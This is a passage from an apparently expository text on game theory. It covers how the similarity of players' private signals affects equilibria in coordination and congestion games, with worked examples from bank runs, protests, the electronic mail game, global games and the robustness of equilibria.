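In words, each player thinks it more likely that another player has the same signal, and no more likely that another has any particular different signal. Moving weight to matching pairs meets this definition, but the change that added weight to MH does not, because players with signal M came to think others were more likely to have H.

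An equivalent condition is that F_s(K) ≥ G_s(K) for every set K that contains s. If every signal other than s is no more likely under F_s than under G_s, the same is true of the set of signals outside K, so K is at least as likely. Conversely, taking K to be s alone gives the first inequality, and taking K to be everything except s′ gives the second. With more than two players, the condition also means that a player with signal s expects at least as many others to have signals in K under F as under G.

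With two players, any increase in CAD is a series of swaps. For two given signals, each swap adds the same small probability to each of the two matching pairs and subtracts it from each of the two mismatched pairs. Three swaps of 1/36, one for each choice of two signals, turn the depositors' independent signals into the distribution with 1/6 on every matching pair.

Such an increase also occurs when people start sharing sources. Suppose each firm in the investment example reads a forecast that is always "high" in Good and is "high" with probability 0.71 in Bad. With probability ε both firms read the same forecast, and otherwise they read forecasts that are independent in Bad. Raising ε makes the readings more alike without changing the accuracy of either. A firm that reads "high" has a belief b of 0.415, so it invests only if the other firm is likely enough to invest. Investing after "high"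 is therefore an equilibrium only if the probability that both firms read "high" in Bad is at least 0.6, which requires ε to be at least about 0.47. Never investing is the only equilibrium below that value and remains an equilibrium above it, where both firms investing after "high" is an equilibrium too.

CAD is demanding because it requires more exact matches. If the signals have a natural order, a weaker version requires only that the other player's signal be closer to one's own. Contour-set CAD requires F_s(K) ≥ G_s(K) only when K contains s and consists of all signals above or all signals below some level. Equivalently, the inequality must hold for every interval of signals that contains s.

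Suppose there are four ordered signals, and we add a small probability to each of the pairs (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4) and subtract the same amount from each of (1, 3), (3, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2). A player with signal 2 now thinks the other player is more likely to have signal 3 and less likely to have signal 4. The players' signals are closer together, so contour-set CAD has increased. CAD has not increased, because a player with signal 2 is more likely to face a 3 but no more likely to face another 2. The distinction would matter if players acted on signals 2 and 4 but not on 3.

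### More similar signals, more equilibria

The main theorem covers games in which each player either acts or does not. A player with signal s gains

α(s) + β(s)h(A)

from acting, where A is the number of others who act, β(s) is zero or positive, and h is increasing. The theorem requires h to be affine, meaning that each further participant adds the same amount. With two players this is no restriction, because A can only be 0 or 1. The players' signals are private values here: s enters the player's own payoff directly instead of being evidence about a common state. The theorem considers equilibria in which all players use the same strategy and do not randomize.

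For two distributions F and G with the same marginals, Theorem 1 says that the following statements are equivalent:

- F has more CAD than G.
- In every such game, every equilibrium under G is also an equilibrium under F.
- In every such game, the highest participation in any equilibrium is at least as high under F as under G.
- In every such game, the lowest participation in any equilibrium is at most as high under F as under G.

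To prove that old equilibria survive, take one in which players act if their signal is in a set P and stay out otherwise. After the change, each player expects at least as many others as before to have signals in any set that contains the player's own signal. A player with a signal in P therefore expects at least as many others to act, so acting is still worthwhile. A player with a signal outside P expects at least as many others to stay out, and so still prefers to stay out.

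This step uses only conditional beliefs, while the result for participation also uses equal marginals. Each player acts with the marginal probability of P, which is the same under F and G, so each old equilibrium remains an equilibrium with the same level of participation. Any new equilibria can only raise the maximum level of participation or lower the minimum.

For the converse, suppose that F does not have more CAD than G. Then F_s*(K) < G_s*(K) for some signal s* and some set K containing s*. We can use s* and K to build a game in which changing from G to F lowers the highest participation.

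1. Let each player who acts receive the share of other players who act, which is between 0 and 1, plus a fixed amount that depends on the player's signal. For signals outside K the fixed amount is −2, so these players never act. For signals in K other than s* it is 1, so these players always act. For s* it is −G_s*(K).
2. Under G, it is an equilibrium for players to act exactly on the signals in K. A player with s* expects a share G_s*(K) of the others to act and is just willing to join them. No equilibrium has higher participation, since nobody outside K would ever act.
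3. Under F, the same player expects a share of only F_s*(K), so it would lose by acting. Acting on all of K is no longer an equilibrium, and players outside K still never act.
4. The highest participation under F must therefore be below the marginal probability of K under F. Because the marginals are equal, this is also the probability of K under G, which was the highest participation before.

The depositors with c = 2/3 were playing such a game, with K = {L, M} and s* = M. Moving weight to MH lowered the M type's estimate from 2/3 to 1/2. A mirror-image construction, in which players with signals outside K always act, proves the converse for the lowest participation.

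### When the signals concern a common state

In the investment example, and in most models of bank runs and currency attacks, signals matter because they are evidence about a state θ that affects everyone. A player's gain from acting is then α(θ) + β(θ)h(A), where h is again affine. Theorem 2 covers these games if the signals are ordered and players use cutoff strategies, acting exactly when their signal is at or above some level. It compares distributions that have the same marginals in each state.

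If contour-set CAD is higher under F than under G in every state where the two differ, then every cutoff equilibrium under G is also one under F. The argument for Theorem 1 carries over because the signals on which players act now form a set of the kind that contour-set CAD covers. Equal marginals also keep a player's belief about θ the same after each signal, so the expected value of α(θ) does not change, and only beliefs about others can alter the player's choice.

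The converse needs another assumption. In a game with private values, one can construct a counterexample by choosing the payoff for each signal separately. But when the state is common, one can choose payoffs only for each state, and these must give the right incentives after every signal. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar assume that the players' posterior beliefs are affinely independent, meaning that no posterior is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. One can then find state payoffs that leave a player with one chosen signal indifferent, while players with lower signals stay out and those with higher signals act. The assumption is restrictive because it cannot hold if there are more signals than states.

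If β is the same in every state, only the average similarity across states matters. The firms' bonus of 0.1 is an example, since it is the same in Bad and Good.

### Common beliefs and the worst run

Greater similarity also makes common p-belief easier to reach. Take two players and an event about the state. The marginals stay the same, so each player believes the event with probability at least p after the same signals as before. A player who receives one of these signals now thinks it at least as likely as before that the other player has one too. The set of signals after which a player also believes, with probability at least p, that the other believes the event can therefore only grow. The same argument applies at every further level of belief.

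Suppose that a depositor with L or M is at least 70 per cent sure that the bank is weak, and a depositor with H is not. With independent signals, a depositor with L or M assigns a probability of only 0.667 to the other having L or M, so weakness is never common 0.7-belief. If each matching pair of signals has probability 1/6, the depositor assigns 0.75 instead, and weakness is common 0.7-belief whenever neither depositor has H. By contrast, the change that raised the correlation to 1/3 made common p-belief rarer at some levels of p. With independent signals, weakness is common 0.6-belief whenever neither depositor has H, but after that change it is common 0.6-belief only when both have L.

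More similar signals raise the largest run and lower the smallest, so a regulator who wants fewer runs must predict which equilibrium depositors will play to judge whether similarity helps. At c = 0.7, independent signals allow only the smaller run, in which 0.667 depositors run on average. Moving probability to matching pairs of signals adds the larger run, in which 1.333 run on average. A regulator who fears the worst equilibrium would therefore want less similar signals. At c = 0.3, independent signals allow only the larger run, and the same change adds the smaller one, so a regulator who expects the best equilibrium would want more similar signals.

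More correlation can instead improve the worst case. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar show this in a version with three possible values of θ, in which depositors receive noisy signals about the bank's health. As the signals become more correlated when θ is 1/2, the equilibrium with the larger run disappears before the one with the smaller run. At levels of correlation between those two points, only the smaller run is left, so a regulator worried about the worst equilibrium would welcome the extra correlation.

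### Congestion and thresholds

The theorem reverses in congestion games, where acting is less attractive when others act. When CAD increases, a player who acts on a signal thinks it more likely that others are acting too, which is a reason not to act. Greater CAD therefore shrinks the set of equilibria. Conversely, any change that shrinks the set in every affine congestion game must be an increase in CAD.

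Suppose two firms consider entering a small market. A firm with signal H always enters, one with L never does, and one with M enters if the other enters with probability at most 0.7. When signals are independent, both firms entering after M is an equilibrium, because a firm with M expects the other to enter with probability 0.667. When the signals are made more likely to match, this probability rises to 0.75, and a firm with M prefers to stay out. But if both firms stay out after M, a firm with M expects the other to enter with probability only 0.25 and wants to enter. There is therefore no equilibrium in which both firms follow the same rule without randomizing. There are still equilibria in which only one firm enters after M, and one in which each firm enters after M with probability 0.9.

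In coordination games with more than two players, the benefit of participating may not grow evenly with the number of participants. For example, a project might succeed only if everyone joins. CAD guarantees that a player expects more of the others to have similar signals on average, but it does not guarantee a higher probability that all of them do.

For example, let three players each receive a signal of 0 or 1. Under G, either all three receive 1 or exactly one of them does, and each of these four outcomes has probability 1/4. Under F, nobody receives 1 with probability 1/3, all three do with probability 1/6, and each of the three possible pairs does with probability 1/6. Each player receives 1 half the time under both. A player who receives 1 expects an average of one other player to have received it under G and 1.333 under F, and CAD is higher under F. But the probability that both others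 received it is 1/2 under G and only 1/3 under F. If joining costs 0.4 and pays 1 only when all three join, players who receive 1 can join in equilibrium under G but not under F.

Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar use a stronger order, strong CAD, for such payoffs. It requires that, for every number m and every set K that contains a player's own signal, the probability that at least m others have signals in K does not fall. An increase in strong CAD is necessary and sufficient for the set of equilibria to expand in all private-value coordination games, whatever the shape of h. The example also shows that CAD, which implies the supermodular order with two players, no longer does so with three or more. CAD is higher under F, but the probability that all three players receive 1 is lower.

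### Shared goals and free-riding

In a protest, people want to act together but would also like others to take on the effort and risk. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, find that more similar information helps people achieve a goal when it is difficult but hinders them when it is easy.

Basak and colleagues introduce the problem with Abe and Bob, who each decide whether to work on a project of high or mediocre quality. If both work, they complete it for certain, and if only one does, they complete it with probability q. Completing a high-quality project gives each of them 1, whether or not he worked, and working costs c. A signal of 1 proves that the quality is high, but a signal of 0 does not prove that it is mediocre. Let x be the probability that the other man has also received a 1, given that one has received it oneself. If they work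 only after a 1, a man with that signal is willing to work if

(1 − q)x + q(1 − x) ≥ c.

The left side is the probability that his effort decides the outcome. His effort adds 1 − q if the other works and q if not.

Suppose c = 0.5 and each man has a 40 per cent chance of receiving a 1 when the quality is high. If the signals are independent given high quality, x is 0.4 and the condition becomes q ≥ 0.5. If the signals are more alike, so that x is 0.8, the condition becomes q ≤ 0.5. When q is low, the project needs both men, and each wants to be confident that the other will work. When q is high, one man is nearly enough, and a man who expects the other to work would rather leave it to him.

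The general model has two groups of uncertain size, each with its own signal. A protest succeeds if more than n people take part, so a participant's effort matters only if exactly n others take part. Basak and colleagues call the setting an encouragement environment if this exact number is more likely when both groups take part than when only the participant's own group does, and a discouragement environment if it is less likely. If each group's size follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, the probability of exactly n others is e^(−2N)(2N)ⁿ/n! when both groups take part and e^(−N)Nⁿ/n! when only one does. The ratio of the first to the second is 2ⁿe^(−N), which exceeds 1 if n is above N/ln 2, or about 1.44N. With an average of 100 people in each group, more participation encourages people to join when success takes at least 146 people and discourages them when it takes fewer.

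In encouragement environments, greater CAD never lowers the highest equilibrium participation when change is beneficial. In discouragement environments, it never raises this maximum, provided a further condition rules out new equilibria with higher participation. The condition holds, for example, if everyone willing to join when only their own group takes part is already joining. Basak and colleagues add that the supermodular order would not give this result, because signals that become more similar in that order can still reduce participation in an encouragement environment.

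When the two groups see more similar signals, they are more likely to turn out together but also more likely to stay at home together, so higher participation does not automatically make success more likely. Basak and colleagues show that in an encouragement environment with Poisson groups that follow the same strategy, greater similarity still cannot lower the highest possible probability of success. They apply this to governments that restrict the press. Citizens may still learn about bad policies, but they become less sure that others have too. A government that only a very large protest could topple benefits from this uncertainty, but a weaker one may face larger protests as a result. Similarly, committee members with diverse information cast more votes for a costly but justified decision if few votes are enough, and fewer if many are needed.

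The first experimental evidence agrees with the theory. In *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026), more similar information lowered costly reporting of harmful content by 17 percentage points when few reports were enough to remove it and raised reporting by 34 points when many were needed.

The direction of the effect also depends on the state in which signals become more alike. In the main model, success when change is not beneficial does people no harm beyond their wasted effort. Basak and colleagues show that if success in that state is harmful, making signals more alike in that state has the opposite effects.

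### Where the theorems stop

Many changes in information neither increase nor decrease CAD, and the theorems do not establish the effects of these changes in general. Even an irrelevant detail can make two distributions impossible to rank. Suppose that half of the depositors' M signals, chosen at random, arrive in red ink and half in blue. If M types then become more likely to face each other, a depositor with a red M also thinks she is more likely to face a blue M. Because a blue M counts as a different signal, CAD has not increased. The theorem for private values excludes such cases by assuming that different signals always imply different payoffs.

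The restriction to symmetric equilibria without randomization matters less in coordination games than in the congestion example. For a two-player investment game, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar show that an increase in CAD never rules out an action that a player could rationally choose under common certainty of rationality. They also extend the main theorem to players who differ in how much their actions affect others.

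Timing is a more serious limit, because people often receive several signals before they act. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, show that signals can become more alike in every period while coordination becomes harder. Two players decide whether to pay c to invest, and each gets back 1 only if the state is Good and both invest. The state is Good or Bad with equal probability, and each player sees two signals before deciding. In the Bad state, all signals are bad news. In the Good state, each signal is good news with probability 4/5, so one piece of good news proves the state is Good.

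If the players' signals are independent in Good, a player with some good news believes that the other has none with probability 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. Investing after any good news is therefore an equilibrium if c is at most 0.96. Suppose instead that in each period in Good, both players receive good news with probability 18/25, both receive bad news with probability 3/25, and each mismatch has probability 2/25. Every signal is as accurate as before, but CAD is higher within each period. A player who has had one piece of good news and one of bad news now believes that the other had bad news with probability 1/10 in the period when its own news was good, and 3/5 in the period when its own news was bad. The other therefore has only bad news with probability 1/10 × 3/5, or 0.06, and the player will not invest if c is above 0.94. That leaves only players with two pieces of good news who might invest.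 Each believes that the other also has two with probability only 0.81, so they will not invest either. For any c above 0.94 and up to 0.96, the extra similarity eliminates all investment.

This is consistent with Theorem 1, because each player acts on the whole sequence of signals, and the sequences have not become more alike in the CAD sense. A player with mixed news is now less confident that the other has had any good news. Awaya and Krishna prove that the problem persists over longer periods. When a single piece of good news is conclusive and there are enough signals, there is always a range of p for which the Good state can be common p-belief with the less correlated signals but not with the more correlated ones.

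## How small private doubts remove equilibria

If two depositors always receive identical signals and learn from them that θ is 1/2, that value is common knowledge, and they can either both stay or both run in equilibrium. A slight departure from common knowledge can eliminate one of these equilibria, even if every player is nearly certain of the payoffs and of what the others believe.

### The electronic mail game

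The best-known example is from *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989). Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. In the first of two states, both get 2 if both choose A. In the second, both get 2 if both choose B. In either state, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4. All other payoffs are 0. If the second state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium, because B is worthwhile for a player who thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other will choose B.

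Only Lizzi learns the state. In the second state, the computers automatically exchange messages: Lizzi's sends one to Joanna's, Joanna's confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability ε, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through the argument with a probability of 0.51 for the first state. Suppose that ε is 0.1.

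1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that it is the first state. A is better for her there unless she is certain that Joanna will choose B, and the argument takes it that she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either it is the first state or Lizzi's message went astray. The first state has probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.049), or 0.91. A then pays at least 1.82 on average and B at most −3.47, so Joanna chooses A.
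3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows that it is the second state but has received no confirmation. Her message went astray with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 0.526, and in that case Joanna chooses A. B therefore pays at most −1.16, while A pays 0. Lizzi chooses A.
4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she knows the state and knows that Lizzi knows it. But she has heard nothing since, so she gives a probability of 0.526 to Lizzi's having sent only one message and choosing A. Joanna also chooses A.

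The same calculation applies after every further message, so the players choose A however many messages get through, even though they learn more about what the other knows with each one. More reliable communication does not change this, because a player waiting for a reply believes that her own last message was lost with probability ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), which is above 1/2 however small ε is.

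Two generals who rely on a single message do better than two who exchange automatic confirmations, because the sender is 90 per cent sure that the message has arrived and the recipient has no confirmation to wait for. With Rubinstein's payoffs and a single message, Lizzi, the sender, would expect 1.4 from choosing B in the second state, and there would be an equilibrium in which both players choose B once the message has arrived. Automatic confirmations remove this equilibrium because each one leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can also fail when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

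### Infection and risk dominance

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning an infection argument. It starts with types (players with a particular signal) for whom one action is dominant. Other types choose the same action because they think they are likely enough to face those types, and the action spreads to further types in the same way.

Whether an action can spread depends on the payoffs. Suppose that the two firms share the belief b = 0.4, at which both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Add a small probability ε, unrelated to the state, that firm 1 cannot borrow and so cannot invest. If it can borrow, its computer sends a message to firm 2's, and automatic confirmations follow as before. At b = 0.4, a firm invests only if it thinks the other will invest with probability at least 0.7. If firm 2 receives no message, it thinks it slightly more likely than not that firm 1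 cannot borrow, so it does not invest. Firm 1 then does not invest if it receives no confirmation. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so no type of either firm invests.

At b = 0.37, a firm needs a probability of only 0.235 that the other will invest. A firm that thinks the other is about equally likely to invest or not still invests, so the doubt about borrowing does not spread. Investment can spread, though, if firm 1 instead has a small chance of a grant that makes investing dominant and the firms exchange messages when it has no grant. Every type then assigns a probability above 1/2 to the other firm investing, so it invests too. The same grant would not spread investment at b = 0.4. A designer who controls the firms' signals can deliberately start such a chain.

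The dividing line is what economists call risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to take either. With q = 1/2, a firm's payoff from investing is

0.55 − 1.55b + 0.05,

which is positive if b is below 0.60/1.55, or 0.387. This value is the midpoint of the band with two equilibria, which runs from 0.355 to 0.419. Between 0.387 and 0.419, both firms would earn more if both invested, but staying out is risk dominant because a firm that invests alone loses more than it would gain by investing together.

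*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) extends the idea to games with more actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. At b = 0.4, both investing is 0.7-dominant and neither investing is 0.3-dominant. The belief potential of an information structure measures how strongly beliefs can spread from one type to the next. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one left.

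### Global games

The email game needs an unusual communication system, but in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) obtain a similar result from ordinary measurement error. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with some noise. For games with two players and two actions, they prove that as the noise vanishes, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies forces the players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

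Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, illustrate the argument with the payoffs of the two depositors, for whom staying pays θ, or θ − 1 if the other runs. Each depositor sees xᵢ = θ + σεᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent standard normal errors, and beforehand every value of θ is equally likely. A depositor with signal x therefore expects θ to be x, and believes that the other's signal is normal with mean x and standard deviation √2σ. If the other runs whenever its signal is below k, staying pays on average

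x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The second term is the probability that the other runs.

Suppose σ is 0.1. A depositor with a signal below 0 runs whatever the other depositor does. A depositor with a signal slightly above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's signal is below 0, and so runs too. Setting the formula to zero with k = 0 shows that everyone with a signal below 0.148 runs. In the next round, k is 0.148 and the limit rises to 0.245. Staying is dominant above 1, and the same reasoning works downwards from there.

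| Round of elimination | Depositors run if the signal is below | Depositors stay if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two chains meet at 1/2. A depositor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff assigns probability 1/2 to the other's signal being lower, so the cutoff must be the θ at which staying is just worthwhile when the other depositor stays with probability 1/2. This holds for every σ above 0. With less noise, each round extends the chains by less, but they still meet. With no noise, neither chain can start, and every θ between 0 and 1 has two equilibria. Similarly, if the two firms each observed b with a tiny independent error, they would invest when b was below about 0.387.

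The depositors can share many levels of confidence about θ and still run. Suppose that σ is 0.006 and both signals are 0.4. By Morris and Shin's formula, each depositor is at least 99 per cent sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99 per cent sure that both are that sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both staying would be an equilibrium. But both run, because their signals are below 1/2. For any p above 1/2, no lower limit on θ is ever common p-belief in this model, because a depositor at the edge of any such event assigns a probability of only 1/2 to the other being inside it.

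With many identical players and two actions, the selected action is the best response to the belief that every number of other participants is equally likely. Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian. In the three-player project that costs 0.4 to join and pays 1 only if all three join, a player with this belief thinks the other two will both join with probability 1/3. The expected payment of 1/3 is less than the cost, so the project fails if the players observe its cost with slight noise, even though all three joining is an equilibrium when the cost is common knowledge.

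### Public precision against private precision

The depositors had no public information. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) reviews a model in which people do. Each member of a large population decides whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency peg, whose strength is θ. The status quo falls if the share of people who attack exceeds θ. Attacking costs c and pays 1 if the status quo falls. Before anyone sees a signal, every value of θ is equally likely. Each person then sees a private signal x, and everyone sees the same public signal z. Both signals equal θ plus a normal error, with standard deviation σₓ for x and σ_z for z. People attack if their private signal is below a cutoff x*, and the status quo falls if θ is below a cutoff θ*.

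Two conditions determine the cutoffs. At θ*, the share of people with signals below x* must equal θ* itself, so

x* = θ* + σₓΦ⁻¹(θ*).

A person whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, so the probability this person gives to θ's being below θ* must equal c. Bayes' rule weights each signal by its precision, 1/σₓ² or 1/σ_z². Substituting the first condition into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (σₓ/σ_z²)θ* = √(1 + σₓ²/σ_z²) Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − (σₓ/σ_z²)z.

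The right-hand side does not contain θ*. The left-hand side crosses it only once for every z if it never slopes downwards. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is smallest at θ* = 1/2, where it is √(2π), or about 2.51. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every public signal if and only if

σₓ ≤ σ_z²√(2π).

The condition compares a standard deviation with a variance, so it depends on the units. Here θ has the same scale as the share of people attacking, from 0 to 1. The table shows the cutoffs for c = 0.5 and z = 0.5.

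| Private noise σₓ | Public noise σ_z | Largest σₓ with one equilibrium | Status quo falls if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Halving the public noise in the second row restores multiple equilibria. Private signals in that row are still twice as accurate as the public one, so trusting private information more than the public signal is not enough to ensure a unique equilibrium.

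A sharper public signal can bring back multiple equilibria because it makes other people easier to predict. Without it, someone whose private signal is at the cutoff considers every size of attack equally likely, wherever the cutoff is. With that belief, she is indifferent between attacking and holding back at only one cutoff. Suppose the public signal z is 0.5 and people attack even after fairly high private signals. A person at this high cutoff has seen a private signal above z, so she infers that most others have probably seen lower signals and will attack, which makes her willing to attack too. At a low cutoff, she infers that most others have seen higher signals and will hold back, so she does too. If the public signal is sharp enough, both cutoffs are equilibria.

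Morris and Shin find a similar condition for the two depositors, which is approximately σₓ ≤ σ_z²√(4π) when both kinds of noise are small. They also show that a public signal can still affect behaviour when it no longer affects estimates of θ. As both kinds of noise shrink to zero with σₓ staying at twice σ_z², the depositors' estimates come to depend only on their private signals. But after a public signal of 1/3, they stay only if θ is above about 0.70, instead of 0.5, because each expects the other to have seen slightly worse news.

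These results treat the accuracy of public information as fixed. Angeletos and Werning argue that it often isn't, because people in a crisis watch prices, and prices reflect what other people know. They add a market for an asset whose value depends on θ. When traders have more accurate private information, they respond to it more strongly, which makes the price a more accurate signal. In their basic model, the standard deviation of the noise in the price is proportional to the variance of private noise, so halving σₓ divides the σ_z² in the uniqueness condition by 16. As private information becomes more accurate, the condition eventually fails and multiple equilibria return.

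### Equilibria that survive every small change

Building on Monderer and Samet's work, Morris and Shin show that infection cannot remove a p-dominant equilibrium when the players have common p-belief of the payoffs. Each player then believes with probability at least p that the others will play their equilibrium actions, which makes it optimal for each to play their own. In the email game, the second state is never common p-belief for any p above 1/2, but playing B is optimal only for a player who believes with probability at least 2/3 that the other will play B.

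In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1995, published 1997) ask which equilibria survive when the analyst knows only that the payoffs are very probably as modelled. They consider all games with a common prior in which the payoffs are almost always the modelled ones. An equilibrium of the modelled game is robust if every one of these games has an equilibrium where players almost always take the same actions. They give an example of a game whose only equilibrium is strict and still not robust.

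For p below 1/2, they prove that an event that is very likely is also very likely to be common p-belief. With two players, if the payoffs differ from the model with probability ε, they are common p-belief with probability at least

1 − ε(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

With the firms' expected payoffs at b = 0.4 as the modelled payoffs, the equilibrium in which neither firm invests is 0.3-dominant. The formula then gives a minimum probability of 1 − 1.75ε that both stay out, where ε is the chance that something else affects the payoffs. If that chance is 1 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stay out at least 98.25 per cent of the time, whatever they know about each other. The equilibrium without investment is therefore robust. The equilibrium in which both firms invest is 0.7-dominant, which is too high for the theorem to apply, and the chain that began with the doubt about borrowing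 shows that this equilibrium is not robust.

Another sufficient condition for robustness uses a potential function, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Morris and Shin report that Takashi Ui showed that the actions with the highest potential are robust under a slightly weaker definition. At b = 0.4, we can set the firms' potential at 0 if neither invests. It is then −0.07 if one invests, which is the payoff from investing alone, and −0.04 if both do, because the second firm to invest gains 0.03. The potential is therefore highest when neither invests. In general, the potential when both invest is 1.2 − 3.1b, which is positive exactly when investing is risk dominant.

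### Whether the choice of noise decides the result

If a small amount of noise selects an equilibrium, an analyst might get a different one by assuming different noise. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that this is possible very generally. Suppose the model allows enough possible payoffs, and a player could rationally choose some action under common certainty of rationality. Then there are beliefs that nearly match the player's own up to any chosen level and make that action the only rational choice.

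The grant example shows how this can happen at b = 0.4, where investing is risk dominated. Investing spreads from one type to the next if each type believes, with probability above 0.7, that the other firm is one step closer to the grant. In a chain of messages this probability is 1/(2 − ε), so ε must be above 0.571. A firm that has exchanged twenty messages then has nearly the same beliefs, up to many levels, as a firm in a world without grants, but it must still invest. However, firm 1 had more than a 57 per cent chance of a grant at the start, so the modelled payoffs were not the usual ones. Kajii and Morris's bound, 1 − 1.75ε, reaches zero at the same value of ε.

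The two results are compatible because Weinstein and Yildiz consider a single player whose beliefs match the model up to some level, however unlikely that player was to arise, whereas Kajii and Morris require the modelled payoffs to be very likely from the start. An analyst who knows only a few levels of one player's beliefs cannot rule out either equilibrium in the middle band. If the analyst also knows that exceptional payoffs are rare, they can conclude that the risk-dominant equilibrium survives, though others may survive too.

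Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show that in games with complementarities and any number of players and actions, vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome, but which one may depend on fine details of the noise. Morris and Shin report an example with two players and four actions, and a model of currency attacks in which the outcome depends on how much better informed one large trader is than the small ones. But if an equilibrium is robust, no form of small noise can select against it. This applies to games with two players and two actions, and to games in which many identical players choose between two actions.

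The assumption that players have common knowledge of how the noise works is also questionable. Morris and Shin concede that it is hard to defend literally, since the approach was meant to avoid assuming common knowledge. They justify the noise as a convenient way to generate a rich set of higher-order beliefs. Experiments would have to test whether people reason through these chains of beliefs about beliefs at all.

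### When the analyst's model is already uncertain

Kajii and Morris start from a model with known payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the test to models in which players are already uncertain. The analyst knows the players' beliefs and higher-order beliefs approximately, but does not know whether the players also have signals that let them correlate their actions.

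Morris and Ui's first example is the game in which two players get 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second. Without signals they get 1/2 on average whatever they do, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Morris and Ui then add a third state with a small probability ε, where one action is dominant for player 1, and let the players learn about the states through a chain like the one in the email game. Infection leaves only one equilibrium. As ε shrinks, the players in this equilibrium come to match in the first state and differ in the second, so they almost always get 1.

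No equilibrium of the original model without signals is close to this outcome, but adding signals that reveal the state only when taken together can reproduce it. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is called belief-invariant if its recommendations tell no player anything new about the state or the others' signals. Morris and Ui use these equilibria as the candidates for robust predictions. Their main theorem is that if a game has a potential function, the belief-invariant equilibria that maximize the function's average value form a robust set.

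In games with complementarities, the extra correlation does not matter, so an ordinary equilibrium is robust if it has a higher average potential than every other ordinary equilibrium. Morris and Ui apply this to a version of the global game in which neither action is ever dominant. Investing together pays rⁿ⁺¹ in state n and investing alone pays rⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with r below 1. State n has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and each player knows only that the state is one of two neighbouring numbers. If r = 0.9 and p = 0.1, always investing and never investing are both equilibria. In the robust equilibrium, both players invest in states 0 to 5, where the payoff from investing together is above 1/2, only one invests in state 6, and neither invests in higher states. Without dominant actions, infection cannot begin inside the model, but the robustness test also covers nearby games where it can.

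### When two information structures are close

In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) show which small changes in information are harmless in every finite game with bounded payoffs. They define the distance between two information structures as the smallest ε for which the following holds under each structure: with probability at least 1 − ε, the players have common (1 − ε)-belief that their beliefs are within ε of beliefs that could arise under both structures.

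If two structures are close in this sense, every equilibrium outcome under one is close to an outcome of an approximate equilibrium under the other. If they are not close, some game has clearly different outcomes under the two. Bergemann and colleagues prove the first part by having players behave as before wherever they have this common belief. They prove the second part with an infection argument. Players earn rewards for reporting their beliefs accurately, which reveals types that could arise under only one of the structures. An extra action is dominant for these types, and other types copy it if they think it even slightly likely that someone else has taken it. The action therefore spreads under that structure, but no player has to take it under the other.

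As ε shrinks, the players' beliefs in the email game agree with common knowledge of the second state to more and more levels, but by this measure the game stays far from common knowledge. Even when two information structures are close by this measure, their exact equilibria can differ. At b = 0.419 both firms can still invest in equilibrium, but at b = 0.42 they cannot. The two cases count as similar under the theorem because a firm that invests at b = 0.42 loses only 0.001.

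Bergemann and colleagues call an information structure simple if it has finitely many types and no two types of the same player hold the same belief about the state. Every information structure has simple ones arbitrarily close to it. This is the most useful consequence for information design, because a designer who needs elaborate higher-order beliefs can approximate them with a finite number of signals, each of which leads its recipient to a different belief about the state.

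## Designing signals for the worst equilibrium

The public forecast with a bad-state investment rate of 0.722 is the government's best choice only if the firms play the equilibrium it prefers. After an "invest" forecast, investing pays 0 if the other firm invests and −0.1 if it does not, so a firm can lose by following the advice and cannot gain. If both firms stay out, there is no investment even in Good, where publishing the state would have guaranteed investment.

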